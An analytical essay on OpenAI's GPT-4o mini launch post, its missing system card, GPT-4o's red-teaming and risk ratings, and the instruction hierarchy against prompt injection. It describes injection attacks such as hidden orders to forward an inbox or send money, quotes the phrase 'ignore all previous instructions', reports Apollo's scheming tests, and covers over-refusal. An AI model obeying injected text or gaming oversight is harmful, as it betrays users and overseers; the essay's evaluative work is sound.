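# OpenAI's GPT-4o mini launch post and its missing system card

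## What OpenAI published on 18 July 2024

GPT-4o mini is a small, cheap language model that OpenAI released on 18 July 2024. A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to write answers to whatever a person types in. The launch post, OpenAI's *GPT-4o mini* (2024), is mostly about price and ability. A section near the end, titled "Built-in safety measures", has four short paragraphs. It appeared in place of a system card, and much of it concerns GPT-4o, a larger model that OpenAI had released in May 2024.

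### System cards, red-teaming and the Preparedness Framework

A system card is a developer's report on a released AI model's safety tests, their results, the known risks and the safeguards. OpenAI had already published cards for several models, including GPT-4 and the image generator DALL-E 3. The one closest to GPT-4o mini is OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), which came out on 8 August, three weeks after the launch post. On the accompanying web page, OpenAI called the card and its table of risk ratings together "an end-to-end safety assessment".

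System cards are meant to come out when a model launches. In May 2025 OpenAI wrote that they "share safety metrics at launch", a line quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content*. Engadget's reporter cautioned that OpenAI runs the tests behind its published safety results and chooses what to make public, which is also true of system cards.

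Much of the material in a system card comes from external red-teaming, in which people from outside the company try to make a model behave harmfully so that the company can find and fix the faults. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) borrowed an older definition, in which the testers "adopt an attacker's mindset and methods". *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gave four reasons for using outside testers. They find risks that nobody had foreseen, as when testers of GPT-4o heard the model start imitating the user's voice. They look for ways around the existing safeguards. They have knowledge the company's staff may lack, for example of medicine or regional politics. People also trust their verdict more, because they have less of a stake in the release.

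What testers can learn depends on which version of a model they get. Ahmad and colleagues noted that an early snapshot without safeguards can reveal raw abilities but does not represent the safety of the product customers will use. Only the deployed system fully does. They also listed what a developer might disclose about a round of testing: which versions people tested and when, the categories of risk, the testers' backgrounds, and some examples that influenced decisions. Even a well-run exercise leaves gaps. OpenAI wrote that its early work on GPT-4 was "not a comprehensive evaluation of all possible risks".

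The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's own policy for measuring whether a model could contribute to severe harm, and for deciding whether to release it. The version in force in July 2024 was OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). It covered four categories of risk:

- cybersecurity, meaning help with attacks on computer systems;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats;
- persuasion;
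- model autonomy, meaning a model's capacity to carry out chains of actions, acquire resources or copy itself without much human direction.

OpenAI rated a model low, medium, high or critical in each category, once before safeguards and once after, and recorded the ratings in a table called the Preparedness scorecard. For persuasion, "medium" meant that the model could write content about as persuasive as a typical newspaper opinion piece, and "high" meant that it could match someone able to change opinion across a country. For the rating before safeguards, OpenAI promised to test the worst version it knew how to make, including copies that it had trained further for a particular misuse.

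OpenAI could release a model only if its overall rating was medium or below with safeguards in place, and could continue developing it only if the rating was high or below. The overall rating was the highest rating in any category, so a model rated low in three categories and medium in one was rated medium overall. OpenAI has since replaced these rules with a later version of its *Preparedness Framework*, under which it may release a model with a "High" capability once it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks.

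### The model and its scores

OpenAI charged developers 15 cents per million input tokens and 60 cents per million output tokens for GPT-4o mini, making it more than 60% cheaper than GPT-3.5 Turbo, the company's previous low-cost model. A token is a word or a piece of one, and a million of them fill roughly 2,500 pages of a standard book. OpenAI suggested the model for programs that call a model many times or give it a long document, and for customer-support chatbots. At launch it accepted text and images and produced text.

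OpenAI also released the model to the general public on the day of the announcement, when it replaced GPT-3.5 for ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Team users. Enterprise customers were to follow a week later. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, GPT-4.1 mini replaced it in ChatGPT on 14 May 2025, but OpenAI still offers it to developers and will until 14 January 2027. OpenAI recommends that they replace it with GPT-6 Luna, which does have a system card. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists an addendum to that card from October 2026.

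OpenAI compared GPT-4o mini's results on four capability benchmarks with those of two competing small models, Google's Gemini Flash and Anthropic's Claude Haiku.

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-4o mini | Gemini Flash | Claude Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions across many subjects | 82.0% | 77.9% | 73.8% |
| MGSM | School mathematics in several languages | 87.0% | 75.5% | 71.7% |
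| HumanEval | Writing short computer programs | 87.2% | 71.5% | 75.9% |
| MMMU | Questions that combine images and text | 59.4% | 56.1% | 50.2% |

Microsoft, which sells access to the model through its Azure cloud service, repeats the same twelve numbers on its *gpt-4o-mini* page. In a footnote to the launch post, OpenAI explained that it ran GPT-4o mini through its own published test code and, for each competitor, took the highest of up to three available figures, which is fair to them. In another footnote, OpenAI wrote that GPT-4o mini was beating GPT-4 on a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, and it took care to tell readers that an earlier version of GPT-4o mini had earned that result.

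### The four safety paragraphs

The opening paragraph of "Built-in safety measures" is about OpenAI's models in general and does not name GPT-4o mini. OpenAI described two steps. During pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from text, it filters out hate speech, adult content, spam and sites that mainly collect personal information. During post-training, which shapes how the model answers, it uses techniques such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge sample answers and the model learns to produce more of the kind they prefer.

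These are real safeguards, but the paragraph doesn't show how much they achieved in this model. OpenAI also regarded filtering as a supplement, writing in the GPT-4o card that most of the effective testing and mitigation happens after pre-training because filtering the data "alone cannot address nuanced and context-specific harms".

In the next paragraph, OpenAI carried GPT-4o's safeguards and testing over to GPT-4o mini. OpenAI wrote in the first sentence that GPT-4o mini has "the same safety mitigations built-in as GPT-4o ..." using automated and human evaluations in line with the Preparedness Framework. The word "which" could refer to GPT-4o, in which case OpenAI did not claim there that anyone assessed GPT-4o mini. It could also refer to the mitigations, which OpenAI may have checked in both models or only in the larger one.

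"More than 70 external experts" in fields such as social psychology and misinformation tested GPT-4o. OpenAI wrote that it had addressed the risks they identified and would share the details in "the forthcoming GPT-4o system card and Preparedness scorecard". Both documents were to be about GPT-4o, and OpenAI promised no equivalent for GPT-4o mini. It claimed that the experts' insights had improved the safety of both models but gave no example. OpenAI disclosed the name of the model, the number of testers and two of their fields, but left out the versions, dates and examples that Ahmad and colleagues listed.

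Only in the third paragraph does a safety measure new to GPT-4o mini appear. This is the instruction hierarchy, a rule, taught in training, that instructions from more trusted sources win when instructions conflict. OpenAI wrote that "GPT-4o mini in the API" was the first model to use the method. The API is the interface through which developers build the model into their own software. According to OpenAI, the method helps the model to resist three kinds of attack:

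- jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model produce what its safety training forbids;
- prompt injections, which are pieces of text placed in a model's input to make it disregard its developer's or user's instructions;
- system prompt extractions, which are attempts to make a model reveal its system message, the instructions that an application's developer gives it before any user writes to it.

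OpenAI did not say how much the method helps, or whether the ChatGPT version, which most of the public would use, had the same training. The words "in the API" may be a deliberate limit or loose drafting, and nothing else in the post shows which.

In the last paragraph, a single sentence, OpenAI promised to keep monitoring how people use GPT-4o mini and to improve its safety as new risks emerge. Outsiders had little way to check whether it did. On 5 November 2024, for instance, OpenAI announced an update to GPT-4o mini in ChatGPT in one sentence, listing the groups of users who would receive it but not naming any change to the model.

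### The post beside a system card

The post contains no safety results for GPT-4o mini. The only figure in its safety section is the number of experts who tested GPT-4o. The table below compares the post with the system card that OpenAI published for GPT-4o three weeks later.

| Usual content of a system card | In the GPT-4o card | In the GPT-4o mini post |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Types of source, a named data partner, filters, cut-off date | Filters for OpenAI's models in general; cut-off date |
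| External red-teaming | Number of testers, fields, languages, phases, model versions, dates | Number of testers and two fields, all for GPT-4o |
| Safety results | Scores for unsafe answers, over-refusal and several voice risks | None |
| Preparedness ratings | A rating in each of the four categories, with the tests behind it | None; a promise of GPT-4o's scorecard |
| Assessments by outside organisations | Two, by METR and Apollo Research | None |
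| Safeguards | Described risk by risk | "The same" as GPT-4o's, without a list; the instruction hierarchy in the API |
| Known limits | Several, including some without a finished remedy | None |
| Effects on society | Emotional reliance, health, science, less common languages | None |

Over-refusal, in the third row, means refusing or ignoring a harmless request because it resembles a forbidden one. A system card reports it alongside unsafe answers because a model that refused everything could score perfectly on safety.

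OpenAI wrote in the post that it had worked with "a handful of trusted partners" to understand the uses and limitations of GPT-4o mini, but it named no limitations. It named two of the partners, the finance company Ramp and the email company Superhuman, and reported only that they had found the model much better than GPT-3.5 Turbo at pulling data from receipts and drafting replies.

The comparison is somewhat unfair because much of the GPT-4o card is about speech, which GPT-4o mini could not produce at launch. A card for the smaller model could have been much shorter. But OpenAI also tested whether GPT-4o's written answers were unsafe and whether the model refused benign requests, and the same prompts would have worked on GPT-4o mini. The company may well have run those tests, though it published no results from them in July.

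A few figures for GPT-4o mini came out later in cards for other models. The GPT-4o card includes GPT-4o mini as a comparison in its section on African languages. One of the tests there is TruthfulQA, a truthfulness test made up of questions that people often get wrong because of a common misconception. On the English version, GPT-4o mini scored 66.5%, better than the 53.6% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which it replaced in ChatGPT, but well below GPT-4o's 81.4%.

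OpenAI (2024) published more about GPT-4o mini on 12 September 2024, eight weeks after the launch, in the system card for o1-preview and o1-mini, two models that reason at length before they answer. The card includes hallucination rates, which measure how often a model states falsehoods as fact. On a set of about four thousand short factual questions, GPT-4o mini answered 9% correctly and had a hallucination rate of 90%, compared with 38% and 61% for GPT-4o. A gap in this direction is expected because a smaller model has less room to store facts, but its size is useful to know for anyone building a customer-support chatbot.

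On questions about social stereotypes, GPT-4o mini did worse than GPT-4o when the right answer was that the question did not give enough information (89% correct against 97%), but better when the question had a clear answer (91% against 72%). The two models behaved differently enough that a result for one is a poor guide to the other. This matters for the second safety paragraph, where OpenAI offered tests of GPT-4o as assurance about GPT-4o mini. In the same card, OpenAI's main tests of forbidden content and jailbreaks compared the o1 models with GPT-4o but not with GPT-4o mini.

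## Safety testing carried over from GPT-4o

In the launch post, OpenAI implied that the testing of GPT-4o also supported the safety of GPT-4o mini, because outside experts had tested GPT-4o, OpenAI had addressed the problems they found, and GPT-4o mini had the same safeguards. OpenAI didn't lay out this argument step by step, but the post gives the number of experts who tested GPT-4o, which would be irrelevant to GPT-4o mini without it.

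In *GPT-4o mini: OpenAI's more compact, affordable AI model*, the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, wrote that the smaller model has the same safety measures as GPT-4o and that more than 70 experts "tested the model for potential risks". Most readers would take "the model" to mean GPT-4o mini, but those experts tested GPT-4o.

On 18 July, nobody outside OpenAI could check what the testing had covered. The company published the details on 8 August in the GPT-4o system card.

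### The red-teaming of GPT-4o

OpenAI worked with more than 100 external red-teamers, who together spoke 45 languages and had backgrounds in 29 countries. They tested successive versions of GPT-4o in four phases from early March to late June 2024.

| Phase | Testers | Version of GPT-4o | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Early versions, still in development | Audio, text | Audio, text |
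| 2 | 30 | Versions with early safeguards | Audio, images, text | Audio, text |
| 3 | 65 | Later versions with improved safeguards | Audio, images, text | Audio, images, text |
| 4 | 65 | Final candidates, in the voice mode of the iPhone app | Audio, video | Audio |

The phases add up to 170 places, so some people probably took part more than once. In the launch post, OpenAI gave the number of experts as "more than 70". That is consistent with the figure of more than 100, but OpenAI did not explain why it gave the lower figure three weeks after the four phases had ended.

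Much of this work was about speech. Every phase involved audio, and in the last one the testers talked to the model instead of typing. OpenAI asked them to look for new risks and stress-test the safeguards, "specifically those introduced by audio input and generation". Several results in the card are therefore about voices. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-4o not to identify people by their voices, and the released version correctly refused 98% of requests to do so, up from 83% in an early version. That safeguard did not apply to GPT-4o mini at launch, when it accepted only text and images.

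The testers did cover subjects that matter in any medium, including self-harm, misinformation, bias, private information and fraud. But OpenAI addressed the risks specific to text and images in a footnote, where it wrote that it had evaluated both and found "no incremental risks" beyond those in its 2023 cards for GPT-4 and for GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images. Part of the safety assurance for the two media that GPT-4o mini handled therefore rests on work done on an older model.

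OpenAI published refusal scores for GPT-4o's written answers. In the appendix to the system card's PDF, the voice version of GPT-4o avoided unsafe text 99% of the time and complied with harmless requests 89% of the time. The PDF's main text gives 95% and 81% for what seems to be the same test, while the web page gives 99% and 89% in both places. OpenAI did not explain the difference. An eight-point gap in over-refusal is large enough to matter to a developer choosing a model, though neither set of figures is for GPT-4o mini.

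### The scorecard and the tests behind it

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the test results, rated GPT-4o borderline medium for persuasion and low for cybersecurity, biological threats and model autonomy. This made the model medium overall on the Preparedness scorecard, so OpenAI could release it. The ratings describe the model before safeguards.

OpenAI tested GPT-4o's cybersecurity skills on 172 tasks from "capture the flag" competitions, in which contestants break into deliberately vulnerable systems to find a hidden piece of text. GPT-4o had ten attempts at each task and could use standard hacking tools for up to 30 rounds per attempt. It solved 19% of the tasks at high-school level, none at college level and 1% at professional level. It often began with a sensible strategy but did not change course when that strategy failed.

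Persuasion was the most borderline result. OpenAI measured how much GPT-4o's articles and chatbot conversations changed people's opinions on political topics, compared with articles by professional writers. GPT-4o was not more persuasive overall, but it did better than the human writers in three of twelve comparisons, which put it just over a threshold that OpenAI had set in advance. In a study of more than 3,800 people, GPT-4o's audio clips shifted opinion 78% as much as clips by humans, and OpenAI rated the persuasion risk from speech as low.

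In the biology test, OpenAI gave experts and novices questions about the stages of making a biological weapon. It randomly assigned them to use the internet, GPT-4o, or a version of GPT-4o that it had trained not to refuse such questions. The autonomy test included tasks such as setting up another language model on a rented cloud computer. GPT-4o completed some of the steps but none of the full tasks in 100 trials.

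Two outside organisations assessed GPT-4o after OpenAI released its text version. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could cause catastrophes, ran the model on 86 long tasks (77 in the web version of the card) in fields such as software engineering and cybersecurity, and found no significant increase in ability over GPT-4. Apollo Research tested for the abilities a model would need for scheming, which it defines as gaming human oversight to reach a goal. GPT-4o was good at answering questions about other people's beliefs but weak at applying that reasoning when it had to act. Apollo judged it unlikely that the model could scheme with catastrophic results.

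### Where GPT-4o mini appears in the card

GPT-4o mini has no ratings in the scorecard and no results in the refusal tests. It appears in a chart of METR's results and in three tables on African languages.

The chart is the more relevant of these to severe harm because METR chose its tasks as prerequisites for dangerous kinds of autonomy. OpenAI wrote in the description attached to the chart on the web page that GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o mini, but did not discuss the smaller model's result in the text.

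The language tables are a good check on how similar the two models are, though they don't measure dangerous abilities. OpenAI and outside researchers translated two existing tests, TruthfulQA and ARC-Easy (a set of school science questions), into five African languages.

| Language | ARC-Easy, GPT-4o mini | ARC-Easy, GPT-4o | TruthfulQA, GPT-4o mini | TruthfulQA, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93.9% | 94.8% | 66.5% | 81.4% |
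| Swahili | 76.9% | 86.5% | 48.4% | 64.4% |
| Hausa | 58.5% | 75.4% | 42.1% | 59.2% |
| Yoruba | 43.8% | 65.8% | 35.8% | 51.1% |
| Amharic | 42.7% | 71.4% | 33.9% | 55.4% |
| Northern Sotho | 37.4% | 70.0% | 36.1% | 59.1% |

On the science questions, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini score less than a point apart in English, but 22 points apart in Yoruba and almost 33 in Northern Sotho. On TruthfulQA, they are 15 points apart even in English. On a reading test that fluent speakers wrote in Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba, GPT-4o mini trails by 10 to 16 points.

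These figures come from the card's tables because its text contains a mistake. OpenAI wrote that GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 6.1% on ARC-Easy in Hausa and that GPT-4o scored 71.4%, but those are the Amharic scores. The tables list 26.1% and 75.4% for Hausa. The tables are very likely right, because the 26.1% fits the gap of roughly 54 points between English and Hausa that OpenAI reported for GPT-3.5 Turbo in the next paragraph.

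In the launch post, OpenAI wrote that GPT-4o mini "supports the same range of languages as GPT-4o". The two models may support the same list of languages, but GPT-4o mini doesn't work as well in them. This gap weakens the case for carrying over GPT-4o's red-teaming in 45 languages. If GPT-4o mini understands much less of a Yoruba question than GPT-4o does, there is little reason to expect both models to handle a harmful request in Yoruba the same way.

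### Which results carry over

OpenAI's argument works best for dangerous abilities. If GPT-4o cannot solve a college-level hacking task in ten attempts, a less capable model probably can't either, and METR's chart and the language tables both suggest that GPT-4o mini is less capable. GPT-4o's overall rating of medium was low enough for release, and a weaker model should have been rated medium or below.

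This reasoning depends only on GPT-4o mini being less capable than GPT-4o, which OpenAI did not argue in the safety section of the post. The two models don't need to have the same safeguards, because OpenAI rated GPT-4o before safeguards and, in the biology test, used a version trained not to refuse.

However, a model that is weaker in general can still match a larger one at a particular task. OpenAI describes o1-mini as faster than o1-preview and especially good at programming. According to the system card for the two models, o1-mini solved 28.7% of hacking tasks at high-school level and 3.9% at professional level, slightly more than the 26.7% and 2.5% for a near-final version of o1-preview. The final o1-preview did better, with 43.0% and 7.3%. OpenAI did not have to infer any of this, because it tested o1-mini separately and gave it its own ratings. I would still expect GPT-4o mini to have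 scored low on hacking, but I am inferring that from how far GPT-4o was from doing well, not from a test of GPT-4o mini.

The argument is weaker for how a model behaves. Whether a model refuses a harmful request depends on what it learned in its own training, not simply on its size. Some of GPT-4o's safeguards are separate from the model, such as the moderation program that checks the text of a conversation, and OpenAI could run the same program alongside GPT-4o mini. But the post describes the safeguards as "built-in", and OpenAI would have had to train those into the smaller model separately. The same training can also produce different behavior in different models.

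OpenAI's o1 models show that two related models can score almost the same on fixed sets of prompts but differ widely under attack. On OpenAI's harder refusal test, o1-preview avoided unsafe answers 93.4% of the time and o1-mini 93.2%. Outside testers then used automated attacks that kept searching for gaps in the models' defences, and OpenAI reported that o1-preview resisted these 44% of the time and o1-mini only 15%. Anyone relying on o1-preview's results alone would have greatly overestimated o1-mini's safety.

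Later evidence on refusals is more favorable to OpenAI. Its *o3 and o4 mini system card* reports that both models perform about as well as the earlier o1 on refusal tests, so a smaller model can do as well as a larger one. But the smaller model hallucinated more on short factual questions, where OpenAI measured a rate of 79% for o4-mini and 51% for o3.

GPT-4o mini's own results, which OpenAI published in September 2024, are similarly uneven. When asked for people's birthdays, it gave a wrong date 69% of the time, compared with 45% for GPT-4o. OpenAI also tested how much age, race and gender influenced the models' decisions, such as who should get priority for a kidney transplant. On a scale where lower means less bias, GPT-4o mini did worse than GPT-4o when the prompts stated these traits (0.32 against 0.20) and better when the prompts only implied them (0.28 against 0.46).

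Even a perfect copy of GPT-4o's safeguards would have let some unsafe answers through. GPT-4o avoided unsafe answers only 71.3% of the time on the harder refusal test. On StrongReject, an academic test of jailbreaks, it scored 0.22 out of 1 against the most effective 10% of attacks on each prompt.

OpenAI also claimed that insights from the expert testing had improved both models. This is plausible, because OpenAI turned the red-teamers' findings into repeatable tests and in some cases used them to generate new training data, and it could have used both on GPT-4o mini with little extra work. Lessons about misinformation or fraud would still be useful for a smaller model. For GPT-4o, OpenAI supported such claims with scores from before and after the extra training, such as those for refusing to identify speakers. It published no such comparison for GPT-4o mini, so the size of the improvement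 is unknown.

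## The instruction hierarchy and how well it worked

The instruction hierarchy was the only safeguard OpenAI presented as new with GPT-4o mini. OpenAI researchers had described the method in April 2024, three months before the launch, and tested it on an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo.

### The problem and the ranking

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) argued that jailbreaks, prompt injections and system prompt extractions have a common cause. Models at the time tended to give the same authority to all the text they received, whether it came from the application's developer, the user or an outside source such as a web page.

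One example from Wallace and colleagues is an assistant that can read, send and forward email. The user asks it to read the latest message, which comes from an attacker and includes an order to forward the whole inbox to the attacker's address. A model that treats every instruction alike will follow that order. The researchers compared this to a computer that runs every program with full access to the machine. Operating systems deal with that danger by giving programs different levels of privilege, and the researchers wanted to train something similar into language models.

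The instruction hierarchy ranks the system message first, then the user's messages, then the model's own earlier output, and last the output of tools, such as search results and web pages. A lower-ranked instruction is "aligned" if it fits the goals and rules above it and "misaligned" if it does not.

Suppose a developer tells a model it is a car salesman bot. If a user asks for the best family car in their price range, or asks the bot to speak Spanish, the instruction is aligned and the model should follow it. If the user tells the bot it is now a gardening helper, or orders it to sell a car for $1, the instruction is misaligned. Wallace and colleagues also counted a request to explain the Navier-Stokes equation as misaligned, because it has nothing to do with selling cars. The model should ignore a misaligned instruction if it can still do its job, and refuse if it can't.

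### The rule in formal terms

*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), a later OpenAI paper, states the rule precisely. By then OpenAI had split the top level into a system message, which comes from the model's provider, and a "developer message" just below it, which holds the application developer's instructions. The order of trust, from highest to lowest, is system, developer, user, tool.

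Each source's instructions pick out a set of responses that would satisfy them. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses. Take the sources in order of trust, and let Cᵢ be the set of responses that satisfy the i-th source. Then:

- Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ (the responses in both sets), if there are any;
- Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, if there are none.

Each source narrows the choice further, but the model skips any source that would leave it with no possible response.

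Suppose a developer tells a model to answer with exactly one of the words Rome, Oslo and Cairo. The user asks for a city in Europe, which leaves Rome and Oslo. The model then reads a web page containing an instruction to answer "Access granted". Neither remaining answer satisfies that instruction, so the model ignores it and can still answer with either city.

The rule has a gap. If the web page had ordered the model to answer "Oslo", the rule would have allowed the model to obey, because "Oslo" was still an allowed answer. Similarly, the email assistant can read out the latest message and also forward the inbox, so the rule blocks the attack only if the user's request implies "and do nothing else". In 2024, Wallace and colleagues avoided this problem by treating every instruction in a web page or tool result as misaligned. That is safer, but it prevents a model from following harmless directions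 that the user would want followed. They listed this approach as something to refine.

The formula describes what a model should do, but no separate program enforces it. The model learns the behavior from examples, so it can fail to follow the formula.

### How the training works

Wallace and colleagues used language models to write much of the training data. For aligned instructions they used a method that they called context synthesis:

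1. A language model writes a request with several parts, such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish".
2. It splits the request into pieces: write a poem, use Spanish, use 20 lines.
3. The researchers place the pieces at different levels of the hierarchy, for example one in the system message and two in the user's message.
4. They train the model to respond as if the whole request had been in the system message.

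For misaligned instructions, the researchers used "context ignorance", training the model to answer as if it had never seen them. For open-ended chatbots, a language model first wrote system messages containing a rule, such as never to give legal advice, and then user messages meant to trick the chatbot into breaking it. The training answer was either what the model would have written without the user's instruction, or one of repeated attempts that a second check found to follow the rule. If there was no way to proceed, the model learned to refuse.

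For narrow tasks such as translation or summarizing, Wallace and colleagues decided that the model should not follow any instructions inside the text. In one example, the model has to list the main verbs in a passage that contains an instruction to print a greeting instead. The right answer is "are, output", the verbs in that instruction. To generate training examples with such answers, the researchers added a warning to the system message not to follow instructions in the text. They discarded the examples in which GPT-4 judged that the injection had worked anyway, then removed the warning and trained the model on the rest.

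They also trained an attacker model to plant instructions in search results, rewarding it when it confused the target model. They then trained the target to give its original answer despite the planted text. To counter system prompt extraction, they trained the model to refuse to repeat its system message but to answer basic questions about it, such as whether it could use a web browser.

The researchers deliberately trained the model without jailbreaks, attempts to extract passwords, or injections through tools other than the browser. If the model resisted these attacks too, it had probably learned something more general than how to spot the attacks it was trained on.

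### Results on GPT-3.5 Turbo

Wallace and colleagues compared two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. They trained both on the same kind of general data, but only one on the hierarchy examples, so any differences should come mostly from those examples. The two scored about the same on general ability.

The version with hierarchy training did better on every main test of attacks. On the kinds of attack included in its training, the largest gain was 63%, for system prompt extraction. On the kinds left out of training, the largest gain was 34%, and resistance to jailbreaks rose by over 30%. In the text, Wallace and colleagues do not say whether these are percentage points or relative gains. Starting from 50%, a gain of 34 percentage points would lead to 84%, but a relative gain of 34% would lead to only 67%.

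They also tried explaining the hierarchy to the untrained version in its system message. This worked much less well than training, though combining the two sometimes gave the best results.

The training also caused some over-refusal. The trained model did nearly as well as the baseline on most tests of harmless requests, but clearly worse on two. One used harmless questions about the system message, and the other used harmless requests placed inside the text of known jailbreaks. Wallace and colleagues designed both tests to be difficult for a model with this training, and they did not expect it to do noticeably worse in ordinary use.

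"The Instruction Hierarchy" acknowledges that the models were "likely still vulnerable to powerful adversarial attacks". It also covers only text, although images and audio can contain injected instructions too. This limit matters for GPT-4o mini, which also accepts images.

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about prompt injection, thought "improved" was not good enough, because a determined attacker facing a lower success rate will keep trying until something works.

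None of these results are for GPT-4o mini, and OpenAI did not say in the launch post whether it trained that model on the same data or a later version.

### Tests of GPT-4o mini

Around the launch, an interviewer asked Olivier Godement of OpenAI whether the new method would stop users from tricking a chatbot by telling it to ignore all previous instructions. "That's exactly it," Godement replied, according to BTW Media, and he added that OpenAI had been running evaluations. But The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out that the company published no figures for the model's resistance to attack.

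The Decoder instead reported an unofficial test by Edoardo Debenedetti, a researcher at ETH Zurich, which put GPT-4o mini 20% ahead of GPT-4o. The test used *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built to measure prompt injection. A model uses tools in four simulated settings to carry out 97 realistic tasks, such as paying a bill or booking a hotel. The researchers paired each task with several goals an attacker might have, such as sending money to the attacker's account, to make 629 security cases. They hid the attacker's instructions in something the model is likely to read. An attack succeeds if the model carries out the attacker's goal, which ordinary code checks because an injection might also fool a language model acting as judge.

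*The Task Shield* (2024), a paper about a defense against prompt injection, reports that attacks succeeded in 171 of 629 cases (27.2%) on GPT-4o mini and 300 of 629 (47.7%) on GPT-4o. The "20%" is therefore a difference of about 20 percentage points. In relative terms, 43% fewer attacks succeeded on GPT-4o mini.

| Setting | Security cases | Attack success, GPT-4o mini | Attack success, GPT-4o | Tasks completed without an attack, GPT-4o mini | Tasks completed without an attack, GPT-4o |
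|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email, calendar and files | 240 | 17.9% | 40.4% | 82.5% | 62.5% |
| Banking | 144 | 34.0% | 62.5% | 50.0% | 75.0% |
| Travel booking | 140 | 13.6% | 11.4% | 55.0% | 65.0% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 105 | 57.1% | 92.4% | 66.7% | 81.0% |
| All | 629 | 27.2% | 47.7% | 68.0% | 69.1% |

A low attack rate can mean that a model is too weak to do what the attacker wants. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and suggested this as the reason. It may explain part of the gap in banking and workplace chat, where GPT-4o mini also completed fewer of the user's tasks. But in email, calendar and files, GPT-4o mini completed more tasks than GPT-4o and still fell for fewer than half as many attacks. Weakness doesn't explain that gap, which is the best evidence that GPT-4o mini had some real extra resistance. This doesn't prove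 that the instruction hierarchy was the cause, because nobody outside OpenAI could test a copy without that training. The Decoder also noted that Anthropic's Claude Opus did about as well or better.

The size of the advantage is less certain, because these figures come from one attack and the results are sensitive to details. When Debenedetti and colleagues had the attack address GPT-4o by the wrong name, it succeeded 23.7% of the time instead of 45.8%, a bigger difference than the gap between the two models.

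Later papers do little to settle the question. *AgentSys* (2026) lists 30.7% for GPT-4o mini and 51.7% for GPT-4o, but its figures for the four settings are identical to those above, so this is the same data with each setting weighted equally. *ATrust* (2026) has much closer averages, 44.3% and 46.7%, apparently for the models without added defenses. Its GPT-4o figures match the older ones in three settings, but its GPT-4o mini figures are higher in all four. If the measurements are comparable, most of GPT-4o mini's advantage disappears.

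The AgentDojo results also suggest that resisting the phrase Godement discussed was a low bar by July 2024. According to *The Task Shield*, an attack that told GPT-4o to ignore its previous instructions worked in only 5.4% of cases, even though GPT-4o came out before the first model that OpenAI said used the method. The comparison is inexact because those instructions came through tools, whereas Godement was talking about users overriding a developer.

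Outside testers soon got past the protection. One of them, the security researcher Johann Rehberger, concluded that "system instructions are still not a security boundary" (quoted by Willison in *Breaking Instruction Hierarchy in OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini*).

### Retraining GPT-5 Mini

In March 2026 OpenAI published far more detailed results for a newer small model, GPT-5 Mini. *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026), the blog post accompanying Guo and colleagues' paper, describes three obstacles to this kind of training. A model may break a rule because the task was too hard, not because it gave priority to the wrong source. A language model that grades the answers can make mistakes. A model can also score well by refusing everything.

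Guo and colleagues designed the IH-Challenge dataset around these obstacles. Its tasks are simple, such as answering in valid JSON (a standard data format) or keeping a PIN secret, and a short program can check each answer. During training, an attacker model writes a conflicting message, tries it on the current version of GPT-5 Mini and revises it several times, so the attacks become harder as GPT-5 Mini improves. Some tasks contain harmless requests that look forbidden, and GPT-5 Mini fails these if it refuses.

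The retrained model, which OpenAI calls GPT-5 Mini-R and describes as internal, improved on most measures of robustness.

| Measure | GPT-5 Mini | GPT-5 Mini-R |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness over 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Resistance to human red-teamers | 63.8% | 88.2% |
| OpenAI's internal prompt injection test | 44% | 100% |
| CyberSecEval 2, an outside test that includes prompt injection | 88% | 91% |
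| Conflicts between system and developer messages | 86% | 86% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 83% | 83% |
| Chat answers preferred to those of OpenAI's o1 | 71% | 66% |

Chat quality fell slightly, and a separate score for users' preferences also fell, from 0.46 to 0.40. When Guo and colleagues left out the harmless-looking tasks, robustness rose slightly further, but the average score on over-refusal tests fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and helpfulness on safety-related conversations fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

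The human red-teaming is a useful check on Willison's objection because the testers could keep revising their attacks. The training made attacks harder but did not stop persistent testers. OpenAI hired 127 people and usually offered a bounty of $510 for each combination of model and task type, shared among those who succeeded. Against the original GPT-5 Mini, only 1.5% of individual attempts worked, but the testers made an average of 33 attempts per task and eventually succeeded on 36.2% of tasks. Against GPT-5 Mini-R, they averaged 52 attempts per task and succeeded on 11.7%. Having the model also review its own answers for violations reduced this to 7.1%.

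The perfect score on the internal prompt injection test calls for similar caution, because that test uses a fixed set of attacks. When Guo and colleagues trained an attacker model against GPT-5 Mini-R on the IH-Challenge tasks, the attacker's success rate started low and gradually climbed.

In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) of the AI security company HiddenLayer tested 32 configurations of models from several developers, including GPT-4o and GPT-5 Mini but not GPT-4o mini. Their 2,323 conflict scenarios mostly involve requests that would be harmless on their own, such as changing the language of an answer, so that a model can't pass just by recognizing dangerous content.

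Overall scores ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at the top. On average, models followed the system message over a conflicting user message 84.6% of the time, but followed the user's request over conflicting instructions in tool output only 69.6% of the time. Models that did well on the first kind of conflict did not always do well on the second. One version of xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 92.7% on the first and 61.2% on the second.

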